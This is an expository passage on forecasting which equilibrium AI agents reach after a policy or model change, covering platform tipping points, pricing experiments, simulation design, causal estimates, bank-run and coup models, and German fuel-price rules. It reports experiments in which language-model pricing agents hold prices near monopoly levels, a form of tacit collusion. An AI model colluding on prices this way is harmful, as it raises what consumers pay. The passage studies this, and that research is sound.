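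The joining example is simpler. Suppose the platform is empty, the cost is 0.4 and one model advises 30 per cent of the agents. If it advised them all to join, each would lose 0.1, so it advises them to stay out. If its share grows to 50 per cent, each would gain 0.1, so it advises them to join and the other agents follow. Once one model's share exceeds the cost, "none join" is no longer an equilibrium, just as if the cost had been cut below zero.

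These forecasts require models that pursue the combined interests of their clients, and clients who do as they are told. Shaki and colleagues describe such models as a future possibility, since providers currently train models mainly to help one user at a time. If the models interact repeatedly, almost any outcome that gives each model more than it can guarantee itself can be approximately sustained, so there is no longer a single forecast for shares of 90 and 10 per cent.

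### Updating only some of the agents

Operators often update a few agents first and extrapolate from the result, which can fail badly when there is a tipping point. Suppose an empty platform charges 0.4, and the updated agents expect others to join while the old agents respond to the last period's membership. If the operator updates 30 per cent of the agents, they join, lose 0.1 each and leave once they learn from the loss. If it updates 45 per cent, they gain 0.05 each and all the other agents follow. Updating half of the agents at once would therefore fill the platform, but updating a quarter at a time might never do so if each group leaves before the next one arrives.

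Experiments with mixed groups of language models also show effects that don't scale. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in a simulated market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The profit index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The models came from different companies, so the experiment only approximates the rollout of a new version.

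| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

Replacing half of the Claude sellers with GPT lowered the average price, but replacing all of them raised it far above the monopoly level, to a point where sellers lose so many customers that profits fall. Extrapolating from the half-way point would have given the wrong direction. Two GPT sellers were also enough to remove most of the market's stability. The profit figures are less certain. The mixed market's profit index was 0.36 below the average of the two uniform markets, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.76 below to 0.01 above.

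A market that mixes models may also be more collusive than a market with only one of them. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, compared with 0.72 for Gemini alone and 0.79 for Claude alone, though this difference was not statistically significant once Lee allowed for the number of mixtures tested. Gemini opened at the highest price, and its rivals settled slightly below it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which one agent holds a high price and another stays just below it, which keeps the market near the monopoly price. A single seller that skips an update could therefore keep prices high across the market.

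The effect of updating one of two sellers depends heavily on what replaces the old program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two identical language models with long-term goals priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup was 21 per cent when a model less than half the size replaced one of them, 8 per cent when the replacement was a Q-learner that continued to learn, and 2 per cent when it was a Q-learner that had stopped learning.

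Old agents may also adapt to the new ones. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four that repeatedly decided whether to contribute to a shared fund. In evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's rate fell by more than o1's rose, so the group's average dropped from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent. o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these mixed groups, but groups of four o1 agents earned only 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents. A firm that judged the update by how well the first upgraded agents did would have upgraded the rest and left them all worse off than before the update.

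## Can simulation, estimation or field data test such a forecast?

An operator can copy its AI agents, restore them to an earlier state and run them again under a new policy. Regulators can't do this with airlines or depositors, who experience each policy only once. The operator of an empty platform that charges 0.7 could copy the agents with their memories, cut the charge to 0.4 in the copy, and see whether any of them join.

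The operator can save its own agents' model versions, instructions and memories, but it usually can't save the state of other firms' agents or of the people who instruct them. A restored agent may also act differently from one run to the next. In the European Central Bank's fund experiment, copies of one model gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. A single run is therefore weak evidence, so the operator needs many runs.

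### Setting up the runs

A good test runs each configuration under both the old policy and the new one, and varies:

- the starting point, such as the share of agents that have joined, including the real current share;
- the history, since agents that remember a platform filling up may act differently from agents that remember it emptying;
- the random seed, a number that fixes the simulation's chance events, such as the order in which agents act;
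- the mix of agents, including the models and versions that the operator expects to meet.

For each configuration, the operator then reports the share of runs that end at each outcome and the share that haven't settled. The simulated population should be as large as the real one, since group size can change the outcome.

These shares are easy to misread. Suppose the operator cuts the cost from 0.7 to 0.1, and agents choose their best response to the previous period's membership. The tipping point falls from 70 to 10 per cent. The operator runs 100 copies, with starting shares spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

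| Starting share | Runs | Outcome at 0.7 | Outcome at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 10 | empty | empty |
| 10% to 70% | 60 | empty | full |
| Above 70% | 30 | full | full |

After the cut, 90 of the 100 runs from random starts end in "all join". But the deployed platform starts at "none join", so it stays empty. The 90 per cent estimates the share of starting points that lead to "all join", which is the size of its basin of attraction. Running 10,000 random starts would make that estimate more precise but would not improve the forecast for this platform.

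To get the probability in deployment, the operator has to weight the runs by how likely each starting point is:

P(all join) = Σ P(start at s) × (share of runs from s that end in "all join").

If the operator knows the platform is empty, all the weight is on s = 0 and the forecast is 0. If the operator estimates current membership at 8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, there is a 16 per cent chance that the true share is above the tipping point, so the forecast is 16 per cent. Measuring membership more accurately would then improve the forecast more than adding simulation runs.

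If none of 30 independent runs from the real starting point fills the platform, the true probability of its filling could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of 300 runs fills it, that upper limit falls to about 1 per cent. Neither figure allows for faults in the simulator, which affect every run.

### What switching a policy on and off can show

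Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, ask what causal claims a simulated intervention can support. They distinguish two. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if introducing it reliably produces the outcome. Let p₁ be the rate of the outcome with the cause and p₀ the rate without it. Under two assumptions, the probabilities are

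necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁ and sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

In their invented example, 30 per cent of online discussions escalate into severe harassment without a bot that answers the first uncivil message, and 8 per cent escalate with it. The bot's absence, treated as the cause of escalation, has a probability of necessity of 0.73, so most discussions that escalated without the bot would not have escalated with it. Its probability of sufficiency is only 0.24, because most discussions that did not escalate with the bot would not have escalated without it either.

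For the 100 runs above, p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.3. The cut was necessary in 60 of the 90 runs that filled after the cut, or 67 per cent, and sufficient in 60 of the 70 that stay empty at the old cost, or 86 per cent. For the platform that is actually empty, the cut's probability of sufficiency is 0, so even with precise causal definitions, the analyst must choose the right starting point.

One assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the cause never has the opposite effect. It holds in the table, since no start that fills at 0.7 ends up empty at 0.1. It could fail if some agents took a fee cut as bad news, and the two formulas would then give only lower bounds. Paired runs can reveal such a failure if the operator repeats each pair often enough to distinguish real reversals from chance.

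The other assumption is exogeneity, which means that nothing affecting the outcome also influences whether the cause is present. Goyal and colleagues point out that simulations meet it by design, because the researcher decides when to intervene. This is an advantage over historical data, but it can also remove part of the effect. Operators cut fees for a reason, and agents may try to infer it, as they do in models where a policy reveals what the policymaker knows. If the cost changes at random, agents have nothing to infer. To test the real announcement, the operator has to show the simulated agents the announcement and the news around it.

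Goyal and colleagues call the results "simulator-conditional causal estimates" and consider a simulator adequate if its p₀ and p₁ are close to the real rates. The real p₁ is unknown for a policy that nobody has tried, so the operator can only check the simulator against past policies and hope that it is as accurate for the new one.

Training the agents on real behaviour may help. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains them on data from the social platforms X and Weibo, then uses a program to search for the best policy inside the simulation. This makes the simulator's accuracy more important, since the search could favour policies that score well because of its errors.

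### Agents that play someone else

Many policy simulations ask language models to play other parties, such as a chipmaker or a government agency, instead of re-running the agents whose behaviour is in question. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves forecasts. Its dataset, PolicyCast, dates from September 2026 and contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. For 153 policies from 2024 or later, models predicted which of 34 kinds of organization each policy would affect, and whether those organizations would gain or lose.

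One version used a single prompt to ask about all the organizations together. In another, separate agents each played one organization and answered for it. In the last, these agents also read each other's answers and revised their own once. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

| | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss: single prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
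| Gain or loss: separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Gain or loss: after one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Who is affected: single prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Who is affected: separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Who is affected: after one revision | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The single prompt did best in every comparison, and longer conversations didn't close the gap. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, letting agents send each other targeted messages lowered Qwen's gain-or-loss score by 0.09. Debate left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4 per cent of their answers.

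However, the comparison splits the reasoning among separate agents and also changes their perspective. Each agent reasons only from its own interests, while the single prompt asks for a neutral analyst's view, so either change could explain the difference. The reference answers are also a language model's reading of the expert analyses, so a high score means agreement with experts, not a correct forecast of events. One multi-agent version scored 0.96 at predicting whether bills would pass, but 64 per cent of the bills predate the end of its models' training, so the models may have known those results.

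None of these tasks involves predicting which equilibrium a group will reach. The findings are a reason to distrust role-play as a substitute for the real parties, but they provide little evidence about re-running the agents that an operator will deploy.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to that. Le and colleagues restored agents to the same state 121 times and varied what they read next. The agents took a particular action 5.8 per cent of the time without a proposal from another agent, 35.5 per cent with the other agent's full persuasive pitch, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt merely named the action as an option. An operator that mentions joining only in the prompt for the new policy could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the fee cut. The prompts for the old and new policies should describe the options in the same words.

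### A benchmark that contradicts itself

Researchers who compare a simulation with a theoretical forecast need to check the theory too, because results that fit the forecast may make the simulation seem more credible. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) simulated the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), using GPT-4.1-mini agents as depositors who see the bank's condition and read each other's posts. Rajan and Ruaño compared the results with a global-games benchmark that has three errors.

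The benchmark measures the bank's strength by how much it could repay per dollar of deposits if it sold all its assets at once, which is 0.930 for SVB. Regardless of what others do, depositors should withdraw if strength is below 0.70 and stay if it is above 0.926. Rajan and Ruaño place SVB between these limits, where a depositor's best choice depends on what others do, although 0.930 is above the upper limit.

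They then calculate that depositors withdraw if their signal is below 0.251. The cut-off can't be there, because a depositor with a very precise signal of 0.5 would have to withdraw under the first rule and stay under this one.

Finally, depositors withdraw when their signals are below the cut-off of 0.251, but the paper predicts that more than 99 per cent will withdraw because nearly all signals are far above it. With signal noise of 0.05, the paper's own formula gives a withdrawal share of Φ((0.251 − 0.93)/0.05), which is practically zero.

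On these numbers, the theory predicts no panic at SVB. Only the 24 per cent of depositors assumed to need their money early would withdraw. Rajan and Ruaño favour the simulator because its withdrawals lie between the theoretical extremes and closer to the real outflow of 24.3 per cent, but that argument fails once the benchmark is corrected.

The simulation also reproduces the order in which the banks failed, but its inputs make that order likely. SVB starts with the highest perceived risk of default, and the script raises that risk further. The simulated authorities close SVB once withdrawals reach 25 per cent, a figure that Rajan and Ruaño chose to match the real outflow.

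Comparisons within the simulation are more reliable. With the bank's finances held fixed, more connections between depositors made waves of withdrawals faster and more likely. This is a simulator-conditional estimate of the kind that Goyal and colleagues describe. When Rajan and Ruaño checked the model's depositors against a laboratory experiment, the simulated depositors responded in the right direction to a more fragile bank, though their choices varied less than people's.

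### Estimating a global game from coups

When nobody can re-run the agents, a forecaster can estimate a model from historical records. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) does this for coups, using data on 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021, with coup attempts in 839 and successful coups in 376.

In their model, a coup attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of success, b, is positive. Participants gain b if the coup succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. When private signals are very precise, the regime falls if its strength is below b/(1 + b), so the threshold is 0.5 when b is 1 and 0.75 when b is 3. Nobody can observe b or the regime's strength directly, so Baker and colleagues infer both from characteristics such as income, economic growth and democracy.

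The simplest version, with one constant for the benefit and another for strength, reproduces the attempt rate of 7.8 per cent and the success rate of about 45 per cent. (The paper prints the attempt rate as 0.068, but its estimate implies 0.078, which matches the data.) This is a weak test, because two adjustable numbers can usually reproduce two frequencies. A harder test would be to estimate the model on the years up to 2000 and forecast the coups that followed.

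The data don't test whether the equilibrium is unique either. Without using country characteristics, Baker and colleagues estimate the noise in private signals at 1.02, well below 2.51, the limit under which their model has a unique equilibrium. But they calculate every probability as if there were only one threshold, so the estimates couldn't have revealed a second. The limit is also 2.51 only because they set the standard deviation of regime strength around its public forecast to 1. They treat this as a choice of units, but the model already fixes the units by comparing strength with the share of people taking part. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 0.63, although the estimated noise would change too.

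Assuming a unique equilibrium gives point forecasts, whereas bounds from observed data would give ranges. The model was used to examine how history might have differed if one characteristic had been one standard deviation higher.

| Higher value of | Change in attempts | Change in successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −7.1% | −6.0% |
| Coup-proofing | 0 | +15.5% |
| Reliability of information | 0 | +0.2% |

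Coup-proofing is meant to protect a government from coups, so the second row looks perverse. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments in danger are more likely to adopt it, in which case the records link it to weakness that was already there. A government that dismantled its protection because of this forecast could make a serious mistake. The zeros follow from the assumption that only the benefit determines whether an attempt occurs. In reality, a visibly weaker regime would probably attract more attempts.

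Unlike historical records, a simulation can assign the policy at random, which avoids the coup-proofing problem, but its agents may not behave like the real agents in those records.

### A rule change at German petrol stations

A rule change in a market where algorithms already set prices could test such a forecast on real agents and a real policy. German petrol retail comes close. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software that became widely available there in 2017. They had no record of which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Because stations choose whether to adopt, the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from local conditions. After adoption, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only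 if every station adopted.

That study covers a change of players, but Germany also changed the rules on 1 April 2026, when it limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while still allowing cuts at any time. Before that, prices changed up to 22 times a day on average, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. Denter's *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) concludes from theory that such a rule need not lower prices and may raise them.

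*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins (the price without taxes minus the wholesale cost) at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. The estimate for diesel was 2 to 3 cents, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different method and also found higher petrol prices, by nearly 5 cents, and no discernible effect on diesel.

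The rule took effect across Germany on the same day, so neither study could use German stations without the rule for comparison. It also began just before Easter and a month after the Iran war began pushing up fuel costs. Jung and colleagues adjust for holidays and wholesale prices, but anything else that changed in early April would look like an effect of the rule. The petrol result is more believable because petrol margins had stayed within about 2 cents of their level just before the rule began, while diesel margins had swung by up to 15 cents.

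According to RTÉ, a spokesman for the economy ministry objected that the study ignores how much fuel drivers buy at different times of day. This could matter, since the rule's effect on petrol margins was about 9 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at noon, and some drivers can wait for the cheaper hours. An analysis of official price data also found violations at 2,995 of 15,240 stations, according to DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). The study therefore estimates the effect of the rule as stations applied it, which may differ from the effect of full compliance.

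Even if the rule did raise margins by 6 cents, the studies can't show whether stations moved to a different equilibrium. The same equilibrium could have shifted, because a station that can't raise its price again until the next noon has a reason to start high, whatever its rivals do. Jung and colleagues also don't separate stations that use pricing software from the rest. They find that margins rose about 0.8 cents less at large chains than at small and independent stations, but a chain's size doesn't show whether software sets its prices.

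Combining the two lines of research would give a better test. Researchers could identify software users as Assad and colleagues did, then compare stations that have no local rival with two-station markets where both, one or neither use the software. A station without a rival has nobody to coordinate with, so coordination would be an unlikely explanation if its margin rose as much as margins in the two-station markets. Coordination would be more plausible if margins rose most where both stations use the software.

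Repealing the rule would provide another test. The hoped-for lower prices hadn't arrived by September, and the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, was considering whether to abolish the rule, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). If margins stayed high long after a repeal while other conditions were similar, the rule's direct effect could not explain the high margins, and hysteresis would become a serious possibility.
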